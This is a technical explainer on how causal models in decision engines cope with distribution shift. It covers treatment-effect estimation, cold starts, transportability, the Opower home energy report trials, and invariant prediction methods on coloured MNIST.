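# Causal models under distribution shift: degradation, cold starts and adaptation in decision engines

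## Background: causal models in decision engines and how environments change

A decision engine turns the predictions of a statistical model into actions. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, hospitals to rank patients for treatment, and retailers to choose which customers get a discount. Some engines act on their own, and others only advise a person. The model is trained on records from one setting, the source environment, and the engine runs in another, the target environment, which may be a different hospital or the same shop six months later. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of the data in the two environments.

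Most machine-learned models capture only which things occur together. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, although bringing in more storks would not raise the birth rate. A causal model represents what causes what, so it can in principle predict what an action would change, which is what a decision depends on. Causal models also withstand some changes of environment better than purely statistical models do, but not every kind of change, as their reputation suggests. Distinguishing these kinds requires a few definitions.

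### Two meanings of causal prediction

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses "causal prediction" for any task in which a model predicts an effect from its causes. In anticausal prediction, the model infers a cause from its effect. For example, software that reads handwritten digits infers which digit the writer intended from the image that intention produced. A lender's model that predicts default from income and existing debt makes causal predictions in this sense, provided that income and debt actually cause default. This definition does not involve the lender's own choice of action.

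The phrase can also mean predicting what an action will change. Here the standard formalism gives every case two potential outcomes: Y(1), what happens if the engine acts, and Y(0), what happens if it does not. The usual quantity of interest is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X stands for the features on record and E for an average. Only one of the two outcomes happens to a given customer or patient, so no dataset contains the difference between them. Analysts have to estimate it by comparing cases that received the action with similar cases that did not. The result is an average over everyone with features x. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) points out that this average does not identify the effect on any single person.

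The two tasks can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a retailer has loyal customers, 70% of whom buy in a given month with or without a discount, and price-sensitive customers, 20% of whom buy without a discount and 30% with one. A perfect model of purchases ranks the loyal customers first, even though discounts don't change how many of them buy. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) likewise argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that a firm trying to keep customers should target those whom an incentive will cause to stay, who may not be the ones most likely to leave.

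An engine that works from effects acts when τ(x) exceeds the cost of acting. Regret is the value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one. Fernández-Loría and Provost stress that a small error in the estimated effect can cause more regret than a large one. If acting costs 4 points, estimating an effect of 10 as 25 causes no regret, because the engine would act in both cases. If it estimates an effect of 5 as 3, it skips a customer worth treating and loses 1 point. A shift therefore matters to a decision engine only if it moves an effect across the threshold.

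Estimating a CATE from past records relies on three assumptions: unconfoundedness, consistency and overlap (Nilforoshan, Moor and colleagues, 2023, *Zero-shot causal learning*).

Unconfoundedness means that, among cases with the same recorded features, who received the action is independent of the potential outcomes. An unrecorded confounder, which is a common cause of the action and the outcome, violates this condition. Suppose shop staff used to give discounts to customers they had seen browsing, and nobody recorded who had browsed. Those customers would have bought more even without the discount, so the discount will look more effective than it is.

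Consistency means that the recorded outcome for a case that received an action is its potential outcome under that action. This condition needs care when the action comes in several versions. *Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for Coupons Marketing* (2026) deals with coupons of different face values, so it gives each value t its own potential outcome Y(t). If a shop records small and large coupons alike as "discount", then Y(1), the potential outcome under a discount, has no single meaning.

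Overlap means that every relevant kind of case had some chance of receiving each action, so 0 < P(A = 1 | X = x) < 1, where A is the action. If the shop never sent loyal customers a discount, its records hold no evidence about how a discount affects them.

Randomising the discount removes confounding, and it ensures overlap as long as every kind of customer takes part. But all three assumptions concern the environment that the data came from, so an analyst can satisfy them and estimate the effect correctly there without being certain of the effect in another environment.

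### Mechanisms, and what it means for one to change

A structural causal model makes the "somewhere else" precise. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, stating how that variable arises from its direct causes and some noise:

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

PA_i are the direct causes (the "parents") of X_i, and U_i gathers everything the model leaves unexplained. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

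P(X_1, …, X_n) = P(X_1 | PA_1) × … × P(X_n | PA_n)

Each factor is a mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues explain the appeal of this split with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitude, P(A), differs between the two countries because their stations are at different altitudes. The distribution of temperature given altitude, P(T | A), stays nearly the same because the same physics makes high places cold in both. P(T) × P(A | T) is an equally valid way to write the joint distribution, but both of its factors differ between the countries, so neither carries over.

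On this view, every change in a distribution comes from a change in at least one mechanism. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, from the same work, is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) supports this by arguing that some combinations of changes would be an unlikely coincidence. For the distribution of an effect to change while the conditional distribution of the cause given the effect stayed exactly the same, two separate mechanisms would have to be tuned to each other in a contrived way. This argument is only about what is likely, and several mechanisms can still change at once.

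For a decision engine the factorisation has three parts:

P(X, A, Y) = P(X) × P(A | X) × P(Y | X, A)

For the retailer, these are who walks in, whom the shop offers a discount, and how people respond. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone, so the mix of cases changes but the distribution of outcomes given the features and the action does not. Mechanism shift is a change in the process that produces a variable from its causes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change in the function f_i, in the distribution of its noise, or in both, and groups the affected variables into a "shift set". Strictly speaking, P(X) is a mechanism too, but the distinction is useful because a shift in P(Y | X, A) does the most damage to an engine.

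The middle factor, P(A | X), is the shop's own policy, and changing it shows the difference between the two meanings of causal prediction. Suppose half of the price-sensitive customers in the source data received a discount. A model that predicts purchases from customer type alone learns a purchase rate of 25% for them. When the shop stops offering discounts, the rate drops to 20%, so the model's prediction is 5 points too high even though the customers haven't changed. A discount would still raise the rate by 10 points, so a model of that effect remains correct.

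A conditional distribution is invariant if it is the same in all the environments under consideration. Covariate shift means that the distribution of the outcome given all the features is invariant, which is a strong assumption when the features include effects of the outcome as well as causes. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) treats causes and effects separately. If only the distribution of the causes differs between environments, the distribution of the outcome given those causes is invariant. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, likewise assume invariance given only some subset of the features, which is the starting point of invariant prediction methods.

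Even under true covariate shift, where P(Y | X) is unchanged, a fitted model may need adjusting, as Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) warn. With finite data, a learning algorithm tends to choose simple functions that fit well where source cases are plentiful, and the target's cases may lie elsewhere.

### A discount that stops paying

The retailer example can illustrate each kind of shift. A discount raises the purchase rate by 10 percentage points among price-sensitive customers and doesn't change it among loyal ones. Each discount costs the equivalent of 4 points, and for simplicity the retailer pays this for everyone who receives the offer.

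If 60% of customers are price-sensitive, the average effect is 6 points and discounting everyone gains 2. Suppose the shop then opens a branch where only 20% are price-sensitive. The average effect there is 2 points, and discounting everyone loses 2. The break-even share is 40%. The CATE model is still correct at the new branch, giving 10 for price-sensitive customers and 0 for the rest. The blanket policy fails there because it was based on an average over the old mix of customers. An engine that used the CATE for each customer and discounted only the price-sensitive ones would still make money at the branch, though less per customer than at the original shop.

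| Environment | Discount everyone | Discount price-sensitive customers only |
|---|---|---|
| 60% price-sensitive, effect 10 | +2.0 | +3.6 |
| 20% price-sensitive, effect 10 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| 20% price-sensitive, effect 3 | −3.4 | −0.2 |

The figures are net gains in points, averaged over all customers in the environment.

The retailer could have foreseen the loss at the new branch without selling anything there. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, give the standard formula, which weights each source case by how much commoner its features are in the target:

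target effect = E_source[w(X) × τ(X)], with w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

Price-sensitive customers get a weight of 0.2/0.6, or one third, and loyal customers get 0.8/0.4, or 2. The weighted average effect is 0.6 × 1/3 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 × 0 = 2 points, which is correct. With many features, the weights can't be calculated by hand this way. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) notes that a well-calibrated classifier trained to distinguish source cases from target cases provides them.

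Then a competitor responds with permanent low prices, and the effect of the discount on price-sensitive customers falls from 10 to 3 (last row of the table). Targeted discounts now lose 1 point on each customer who receives one, so the best policy is to offer none. Reweighting cannot reveal this, because it only changes how much each old record counts, and every old record comes from a time when the effect was 10. The formula still gives an average effect of 2 points, when the true average is 0.6.

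The formula is valid only if potential outcomes, given the recorded features, have the same distribution in both environments. Asiaee and colleagues call this outcome transportability. More generally, a quantity in the target is transportable if source data plus stated causal assumptions suffice to compute it. Outcome transportability can fail even without a competitor. Suppose the shop records age but not price sensitivity. Among customers under 30, 60% are price-sensitive in the source, so the CATE for that age group is 6. In the target, 20% are, and the CATE is 2. Each type of customer responds as before, but the CATE has fallen from above the cost to below it. The engine cannot distinguish this change in the hidden mix of customers from a change in their behaviour.

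*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) makes a related distinction between intrinsic shifts, which occur in the process that produces a variable from all its causes, and the shifts an analyst observes when confounders are hidden or the records come from a selected group. Asiaee and colleagues mention that the same problem can also arise when the action is carried out differently in the target than in the trial, or when a person's outcome depends on how many people nearby received the action. They note that without outcomes from the target, analysts cannot use the data to test whether the assumption holds.

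### Three cold starts

An engine faces a cold start when it has to act in a situation that has not yet produced any outcomes. The cold-start gap lasts from the arrival of the new situation until there are enough outcomes to fit a better model, so its length depends on how fast outcomes come in. People use "cold start" for at least three problems, which leave the engine with quite different evidence.

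A new population is the mildest kind of change. A retailer opening a branch in a new town has full records from its old branch and can get a list of local customers before making any offers. *Causal Generalization of Continuous Treatment Effects under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies this setting, where features, actions and outcomes are available from the source but only features are available from the target. The retailer can use the list to reweight its old records if similar customers respond the same way in both places and every kind of customer in the new town also appears in the old data. If a kind of customer is missing from the old data, there are no records of them to reweight.

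A new action creates a different gap in the data. Say the shop has never offered free delivery. It knows its customers well and has years of outcomes under discounts and under no offer, but overlap fails completely for free delivery because no customer has ever had any chance of receiving it. Nilforoshan and colleagues give newly discovered drugs and newly passed policies as examples. The engine does have a description of the action, such as a drug's chemistry. If effects vary smoothly with that description, the effects of similar past actions provide information about the effect of the new one. This smoothness is an assumption, and a drug whose description resembles those of earlier drugs may still have different effects.

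After a mechanism changes, the evidence can still look complete. The same customers come in, the shop makes the same offer, and there are plenty of old outcomes, but the process that produced them no longer operates. Fresh features do not help, because P(X) may not have changed. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025) state in *Adapting, Fast and Slow* that if the outcome's mechanism may have changed in any way, source data do not help in learning the new one.

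Only new outcomes can then correct the model, and estimating an effect takes many of them. With 100 price-sensitive customers, half of them given a discount, and purchase rates near 20% and 30%, the standard error of the estimated effect is between 8 and 9 points, too large to distinguish an effect of 10 points from one of 3. Reducing it to 2 points takes more than 900 customers in each group. An engine that has stopped making the offer collects no outcomes under it, so it cannot detect whether the effect has recovered.

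### What the learner gets from the target

The main technical approaches are also named according to which target data are available at training time. According to *Deep Generative Models in Condition and Structural Health Monitoring* (2025), the main difference between domain generalisation and domain adaptation is that generalisation uses only source environments, while adaptation may also use target data, even if they are scarce. Adaptation is unsupervised when the target data contain features but no outcomes, and supervised when they also include some labelled cases, usually few. The simple baseline for all these approaches is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which fits the model with the lowest average error on the training data, usually after pooling the source environments.

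Meta-learning trains a model across many tasks so that a new task needs little or no data of its own. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) distinguishes this from domain generalisation, which looks for one predictor that works in unseen environments without modification. The meta-learner in the work the paper discusses instead uses additional data from the new task to learn a good predictor for it. The method of Nilforoshan and colleagues treats each past action as a task and gives the model the action's description, so that it can make zero-shot predictions, meaning predictions for a new action without any outcomes from it.

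| Setting | Data from the target during training | For the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | None | Records from several towns, for use in a town nobody has sampled |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Features | A list of the new town's customers, with no purchases |
| Supervised domain adaptation | Features and some outcomes | The same list plus the first few hundred offers and their results |
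| Meta-learning | Little or none for the new task | Many past promotions with their descriptions, then a new one |

Authors use these names differently. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim reserve "domain adaptation" for settings with a small labelled sample from the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues allow unlabelled target cases in domain generalisation, and call the setting with labelled target cases "asymmetric multi-task learning". It is therefore safer to check which data a method uses than to rely on the name of the setting. The term "labelled case" is also ambiguous. In outcome prediction, it means a set of features with the outcome attached. In effect estimation, it must also include the action, and the sample needs cases both with and without the action.

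Even with outcomes from the target, the operator of a decision engine must decide how much weight to give the source data. Suppose a retailer pools 10,000 old records of price-sensitive customers, where the effect was 10, with 100 new ones, where it is 3. If the share of discounts is the same in both, the pooled estimate is about 9.9 and the engine keeps losing money. Negative transfer occurs when adding source data makes the target model worse than using target data alone. The opposite mistake is to discard 10,000 good records because of noise in 100 new ones. Knowing which causal mechanisms have shifted would settle the choice, but Kostin and colleagues point out that no amount of source data can establish that a relationship is invariant between source and target. The operator has to assume invariance on other grounds or collect outcomes from the target.

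## Home energy reports: predicting effects at 101 new sites from ten

Opower, an American company, ran energy-saving programmes for electricity utilities. Its main tool was the Home Energy Report, a two-page letter that compared a household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in similar-sized homes and gave tips for saving energy. Almost every launch was a randomised trial, in which the utility chose customers for the programme, sent the letter to a random subset of them and kept the rest as a control group. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) gathered the results of all 111 trials that began before February 2013, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities. The letter reduced electricity use by an average of 1.31% in the first year. The effect ranged from 0.50% to 2.63% across sites, which is far more variation than chance would produce.

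A utility that has not yet sent any letters has to estimate their effect from other utilities' trials. Allcott tested such estimates by using household records from the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101, where trials later measured it. Conditions for prediction were good because the ten trials covered 508,295 households in different parts of the country, the letter was nearly the same everywhere, and only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year.

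### Deriving the prediction

Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the shares of households with features x at the source and target sites, and let τ_S(x) and τ_T(x) be their CATEs. The average effect at the target is

target effect = Σ_x τ_T(x) p_T(x)

The utility can work out p_T(x) from its customer list, but it can't estimate τ_T(x) before it has sent any letters. If the two CATEs are equal, it can use the one from the source:

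target effect = Σ_x τ_S(x) p_T(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p_S(x) gives the weighting formula from the background section:

target effect = Σ_x [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] τ_S(x) p_S(x) = E_S[w(X) τ_S(X)]

This is importance weighting. For continuous features, densities replace the shares and an integral replaces the sum. If the source data come from a randomised trial, the analyst doesn't need to estimate the CATE, because the difference between the weighted mean outcomes of the treated and control groups gives the same answer.

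The derivation relies on two conditions. The first, which Allcott calls external unconfoundedness, is that the letter has the same effect at both sites on households with the same recorded features, so τ_S(x) can replace τ_T(x). This is a weaker form of outcome transportability because the electricity use of those households can still differ between sites. The second, external overlap, is that every kind of household at the target also occurs at the source, which allows the division by p_S(x).

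Suppose 20% of homes at the source and 40% at the target have electric heating. At the source, the letter reduces use by 2.5% in electrically heated homes and 1.5% in the others, or 1.7% on average.

| Homes | Source share | Target share | Weight | Source effect | Contribution to target effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric heating | 20% | 40% | 2 | 2.5% | 0.2 × 2 × 2.5 = 1.0 |
| Other heating | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 1.5% | 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 0.9 |

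The predicted effect at the target is 1.9%. Suppose external unconfoundedness fails. Households interested in saving energy respond by 2 percentage points more than other households with the same heating, and nobody recorded this interest. If 70% of households at the source are interested and 40% at the target, the effect is 0.6 points lower at the target for homes with either kind of heating. The true average there is 1.3%, but reweighting still gives 1.9%, even though the source trial measured its own effects correctly.

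### Predicted and realised savings

Allcott's household records contained 12 features, and he kept the four that clearly changed the effect: electricity use relative to the neighbours, electric heating, having a pool, and floor area. Electrically heated homes, for example, saved about one percentage point more than other homes.

For the later sites he had only average features, so he could not calculate the full density ratio and instead used two common methods that need only averages. Linear prediction assumes that the effect changes in proportion to each feature, and adjusts the source effect for the difference in average features. The reweighting method weights the source households as evenly as possible while making their weighted average features match the target's.

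| Estimate | Average saving |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, linear prediction | 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, reweighted prediction | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

All four figures include a small correction for how often each site mailed the letter. The linear prediction was 0.66 points too high, which overstated the savings by about half, and the reweighted one was 0.41 points too high, which overstated them by about a third. Allcott calculates that errors of this size would overstate the first-year savings from a nationwide programme by $560 million to $920 million.

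Adjusting for household features did not improve the predictions. The reweighted prediction was almost identical to the raw result from the first ten sites, and linear prediction moved the estimate further from the truth, mainly because electric heating was more common at the later sites. When Allcott predicted each of the 101 sites separately, the predictions did not correlate with the measured effects.

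More detailed data on the target sites' recorded features, beyond their averages, would probably not have made the prediction accurate. Allcott checked this within the first ten sites, where he had complete household records, by predicting each site from the other nine. The average error was 0.33 points with no adjustment, 0.46 with linear prediction, and 1.28 with weighting by an estimated density ratio, which gave enormous weights to a handful of households at two of the sites. After he removed households with poor overlap, the error from weighting fell to 0.45 points, still worse than the 0.32 with no adjustment.

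Errors like these can change a utility's decision. Assuming each letter costs $1, the cost of saving a kilowatt-hour over the first two years was 14 times higher at the worst site than at the best. The cost at the best site was below published estimates for other conservation programmes, while the cost at the worst was well above them. One early partner stopped its programme because the savings were too small for the cost.

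### Why the early sites responded more

Site selection bias arises when the sites that adopt or evaluate a programme respond systematically differently from the sites where the results will be used. With many source sites, external unconfoundedness requires only that differences in conditional average treatment effects (CATEs) between sites average out, as they would in a random sample of sites. Opower's founders instead approached 50 to 100 utilities and went ahead with the first ten that agreed.

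Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to agree, and their customers responded more strongly to the letter. The average income in the neighbourhoods of the first ten sites was $73,800, compared with $59,300 at the later sites. According to Allcott, neither Opower nor the utilities had much idea at the time how the effect would vary, so this was not a deliberate attempt to find the most responsive customers.

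A utility's ownership had a similar influence. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until early trials had shown that the programme worked and states had tightened their conservation requirements. Other things being equal, the letter's effect was about half a percentage point smaller at these utilities than at cooperatives and other non-profit utilities. Allcott suggests that customers of investor-owned utilities may trust the utility less or pay less attention to what it sends.

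Utilities that ran several trials also tended to begin with their heaviest users, who have more electricity to save. At these utilities, each new trial had an effect 0.09 points smaller than the one before, and differences in average use accounted for about a third of that decline. The utilities chose this order deliberately, and it was sensible, since a utility that can send a limited number of letters should start with the customers who will save the most. But it also means that a first trial poorly predicts the effect on the utility's other customers.

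The adjustment failed even though household records contained some information on both wealth and heavy use. Within the first ten sites, neighbourhood income, education and hybrid-car ownership did not reliably predict a household's response, so Allcott's selection procedure dropped them. A feature can also be related to the effect differently within sites than between them. Sites with more Democratic voters had larger effects, but within the early sites the relationship was often negative, because the more Democratic neighbourhoods there tended to be poorer and more urban, with more renters. Allcott had to estimate the later sites' energy use relative to neighbours from utility averages. The estimate was 1.09, against 1.08 at the early sites, so adjusting for heavy use could not lower the prediction.

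These prediction errors occurred even though randomisation made each trial a valid measurement of the effect at its own site. Giving up randomisation to cover more sites would not have helped. Comparing electricity use before and after the first letters, without a control group, gave an estimated saving of 2.92% at the first ten sites, when the true figure was 1.67%. That error is larger than either error in predicting the later sites.

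### Drawing the assumption

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general method for deciding when results from one environment apply in another. The analyst draws a causal graph and adds a selection node, S, pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between source and target. Leaving a node out amounts to assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. A simplified selection diagram for the Opower case has these arrows:

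- S₁ → X → Y
- S₂ → E → Y
- A → Y

X stands for the recorded household features, E for unrecorded interest in saving energy, A for the letter and Y for electricity use. S₁ and S₂ indicate that sites may differ in their housing and their residents' attitudes. No arrow points into A, because the utility randomises who receives the letter.

The simplest transport formula is

P_T(y | do(a)) = Σ_x P_S(y | do(a), x) P_T(x)

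where do(a) means that someone sets the action to a, as opposed to merely observing it. The formula gives the distribution of electricity use at the target with and without the letter, and the difference between the two means is the importance-weighted effect derived above. It is valid if holding X and A fixed blocks every path from a selection node to Y. Here X blocks the path from S₁, but the path S₂ → E → Y remains open, so the formula fails. If the utility could record E for households at both the source and the target, it could reweight on X and E together and the effect would be transportable.

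The diagram also shows when extra recording would not help. If a selection node points directly at Y, the response differs between sites for reasons outside the graph, and the analyst needs outcomes from the target or a further assumption. The graph also affects which distribution the weights should use. If the utilities recorded whether people read the letter, for example, the formula would need the share of people who read it when the target utility sends letters. The utility cannot get that share from its existing customer list, because reading happens after the letter arrives.

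Pearl and Bareinboim's criterion is stricter than external unconfoundedness because it concerns the whole distribution of use under each action, not only the effect. Unusual weather at the target may raise everyone's use by the same amount, which breaks the transport formula for Y but leaves the difference between treated and control households unchanged. So how well a model from the source sites predicts the electricity use of target households without letters may not show how well it predicts the effect. When Allcott tested this on the first ten sites, the predictions missed control-group use by about 3% on average, but the size of this error was not correlated with the error in the predicted effect, because control-group use depended mostly on the weather.

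### Adding features of the site

If the missing variables belong to utilities and their regions, one remedy is to record them. Allcott did this for all 111 sites, using features such as ownership, size, average use, and an index of income and environmentalism. Later sites had smaller effects, by about 0.175 points a year. Controlling for the site features reduced this decline to 0.122 points a year, so the features explained just under a third of it.

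Site features also have an overlap problem. Half a million households provide plenty of evidence about electric heating, but ten sites provide only ten observations of utility characteristics. Allcott calculated that 61 of the 101 later sites had combinations of site features outside the range of the first ten, and the household-based predictions had larger errors at those sites. A regression on site features gave unreliable forecasts until it included about 25 sites. With more sites, it improved the forecasts substantially.

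Choosing sites at random worked better still. Given how much effects varied between sites, the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically miss the overall average by about 0.14 points. The average of the sites that joined first was too high, and adding later sites in order of joining did not reduce the error to the level of random sampling until the last 10 to 30 of the 111. A company launching a product can rarely choose at random, since it cannot make a randomly selected utility sign a contract, but a retailer or hospital group that owns all its sites can choose its pilot sites by lottery.

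The regression on site features predicts that a nationwide programme would save $1.45 billion in its first year, compared with $1.80 billion if the 111-site average is applied everywhere. Allcott warns that even the lower figure may be biased, because much of the decline over time remained unexplained.

### Putting bounds on the error

An analyst who doubts that the source and target CATEs are equal can instead assume a limit on how far apart they are. If they differ by at most δ for every kind of household, the average effect at the target lies within δ of the reweighted prediction. For shifts in the outcome distribution, Asiaee and colleagues derive sharp bounds, the narrowest that the data and the stated assumptions allow.

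δ is hard to choose. The effects at Opower's first ten sites had a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points. Using that figure as δ gives a range of 1.26% to 2.06% around the reweighted prediction of 1.66%, which only just includes the measured average of 1.26%. The range around the linear prediction, 1.52% to 2.32%, excludes it. The first ten trials provide no evidence that 0.40 is the right limit for sites that had not yet agreed to take part.

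A sensitivity analysis can avoid the choice by calculating how large δ must be to reverse the decision. If the programme pays for itself only when savings exceed 1.5%, the reweighted prediction supports launching it, but a shortfall of 0.16 percentage points would turn it into a loss. That is less than half the standard deviation between the early sites, so a cautious utility would run a small trial of its own first.

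### Treating part of the shift as random

Sites usually differ in many small, unmeasured ways, even after adjustment for recorded features. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, model these differences as random. Their model turns the source into the target in two steps. The first is systematic and changes the mix of some recorded features, as when a hospital specialises in older patients. The second is random and makes many small groups of cases, defined by features and outcomes together, slightly more or less common, with no preferred direction.

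The random step adds a term to the usual formula for sampling error. Without a systematic step, the difference between the source and target averages of any variable f has variance

(1/n_S + 1/n_T + δ²_dist) × Var(f)

where n_S and n_T are the sample sizes and δ²_dist measures the strength of the random shift. Larger samples reduce the other two terms but not this one. If δ²_dist were 0.002, a source sample of 500,000 people would provide no more information about the target's average than about 500 people from the target itself. An analysis that ignores the term will report far too narrow an interval.

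Importance weighting handles such a shift badly, because it tries to correct every difference in the features, including the random ones. Jin and Rothenhäusler reweight only for the features that they believe have shifted systematically. For the rest they fit a model of the outcome and pool its predictions for source and target cases. In the purely random case, the best share for the source predictions is

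α = (1/n_T) / (1/n_S + 1/n_T + δ²_dist)

With 1,000 cases in each sample and δ²_dist = 0.002, the source predictions get a 25% share. The same δ²_dist applies to every variable, so the analyst can estimate it from how much the features differ, and the method needs no outcomes from the target.

The evaluation used pairs of sites from three datasets, predicting the result at one site from the other and comparing it with the measured result. In a project where 25 laboratories repeated experiments on ten hypotheses, pooling reduced the typical error by up to 40% for one hypothesis, compared with a standard method that combines weighting with an outcome model. The standard method's 95% intervals contained the measured result much less than 95% of the time, while the new intervals were reliable. In a second set of experiments, whose organisers deliberately chose dissimilar groups of participants,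 the new intervals also contained the result as often as intended. The hardest test was predicting the share of people in a US state who earn more than $50,000 from data on another state. The new methods were more accurate than weighting, but for California, New York and Tennessee their intervals still missed the measured share too often.

One reason may be that outcomes shifted more than features did, which violates the assumption of a single δ²_dist. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest trying larger values of δ²_dist for the outcome as a sensitivity analysis. Opower's case conflicts with a different assumption of the model, that the random differences have no preferred direction. The early utilities responded more than the later ones because of how they came to join. A random-shift model could have widened the interval around the prediction, but the prediction would still have been too high.

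### Carrying over a whole distribution

A new site often has outcome data for untreated people. Every electricity utility, for example, knows how much power its customers use before it sends any letters. *Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites* (Bateni, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses such data to predict the entire distribution of treated outcomes at the new site. An average can hide extreme outcomes, for instance when a drug helps most patients but leaves a few much worse off.

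The method first learns a transformation that turns the source's control group into the target's control group. It transforms features and outcomes jointly, so the two sites may record different features or use different scales. A few "anchor" features, such as age, must remain comparable across sites to prevent the transformation from matching, say, young patients at one hospital with old patients at the other. The method then applies the same transformation to the source's treated group to produce an artificial sample of treated cases for the target.

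This replaces external unconfoundedness with the assumption that treated and untreated cases shift in the same way. This assumption is plausible if one hospital gives all its patients better nursing, but not if the hospitals use different doses of the drug. Nobody can check it against data without treated cases from the target.

Bateni and colleagues simulated two hospitals and measured error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the true distribution. When treated and control patients shifted in the same nonlinear way, their method's error was 0.12 standard deviations, against 0.14 for the best competing method. When the two groups shifted differently, their method's error rose to 0.44, while an adaptation of synthetic control had an error of only 0.14. But that competitor did badly in the corresponding linear simulation, so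 it is not a dependable substitute.

A test on real data used human tumours implanted in mice, with breast cancer as the source and four other cancers as targets. The outcome was the logarithm of the time a tumour took to double in size, with and without a cancer drug. The method's predicted distribution was closer to the measured one than its competitors' for all four cancers. For melanoma the distance was 0.19, against 0.33 for the next best method. For lung cancer it was 0.47 against 0.49, and the predicted spread was just over half the true one. Each group contained only 25 to 43 tumours, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

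The assumption of a shared shift would probably have failed for Opower. The sites differed in how readily people acted on the letter, and the electricity bills of customers who never received one contain little evidence about that.

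## Coloured digits: learning a predictor that holds across environments

The predictions for Opower's later sites were wrong because households with the same recorded features responded differently at different sites. An analyst with data from several environments can look for such problems in advance by checking which relationships stay the same in every environment and building the model only on those. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, tested a method of this kind on images of handwritten digits, which they coloured so that shape had a stable relationship with the label but colour did not. The task involves no action, so the results concern predicting outcomes, not estimating effects.

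### Why pooled training fails

The digits come from MNIST, a standard image collection. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, with a different error rate in each environment. The label therefore depends on the shape, and the colour depends on the label, each with some noise.

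| Rule | Correct in training environment 1 | Correct in training environment 2 | Correct in test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

ERM pools the two training environments, where colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%. Using colour and shape together is no more accurate than using colour alone. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25, or 21%, of the pooled images, and the reverse is true in only 0.15 × 0.75, or 11%. Colour is more often right when the two disagree, so the most accurate rule ignores shape. In the test environment this rule is right 10% of the time, far worse than guessing.

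| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible shape-only model | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is above the 85% that colour allows, so the network probably memorised some of the noise. The greyscale model did well because the researchers had removed the colour from its images. IRM came within about six points of the greyscale model using only a record of which environment each image came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the usual practice of shuffling all the data together destroys this record. A retailer loses the same information when it merges its branches' sales without keeping a column for the branch.

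### Testing every subset of features

IRM developed from an earlier method, invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The distribution of the outcome given all its direct causes is invariant unless the outcome's own mechanism changes. The method looks for sets of features with this property:

1. Choose a subset of the features and fit a regression of the outcome on it.
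2. Test whether the regression coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in every environment, and reject the subset if they differ by more than chance would explain.
3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one.
4. Report only the features that appear in all the subsets that passed.

A faster version of step 2 fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

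The last step provides a guarantee. Let S* be the true set of direct causes and α the significance level of the test. S* passes with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the features common to all passing subsets must lie inside S*, so

P(reported features ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

At α = 5%, the method wrongly names a feature as a direct cause at most 5% of the time, however many subsets it tests. It also gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients, including the effect of the engine's past action if that action is one of the features.

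The main version of the method assumes a linear model without hidden confounders of the outcome and its causes. The analyst does not need to know what changed between environments, but must not define the environments by the outcome or its consequences. A lender can split its records by branch or by year, but not by which customers later received a debt-collection letter.

### Why the answer is often empty

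If someone had already extracted shape and colour from the images, the method would have two features to test. In every environment, about half the images belong to each class.

| Features used | Probability that the indicated label is right, environment 1 | Environment 2 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | Yes |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | No |
| Both, when they agree | 92% | 96% | No |

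Shape passes, but so does the empty set. The two have no feature in common, so the method reports no features, even with unlimited data. The empty set passes whenever the outcome has the same distribution in every environment, which is always true if there is only one environment.

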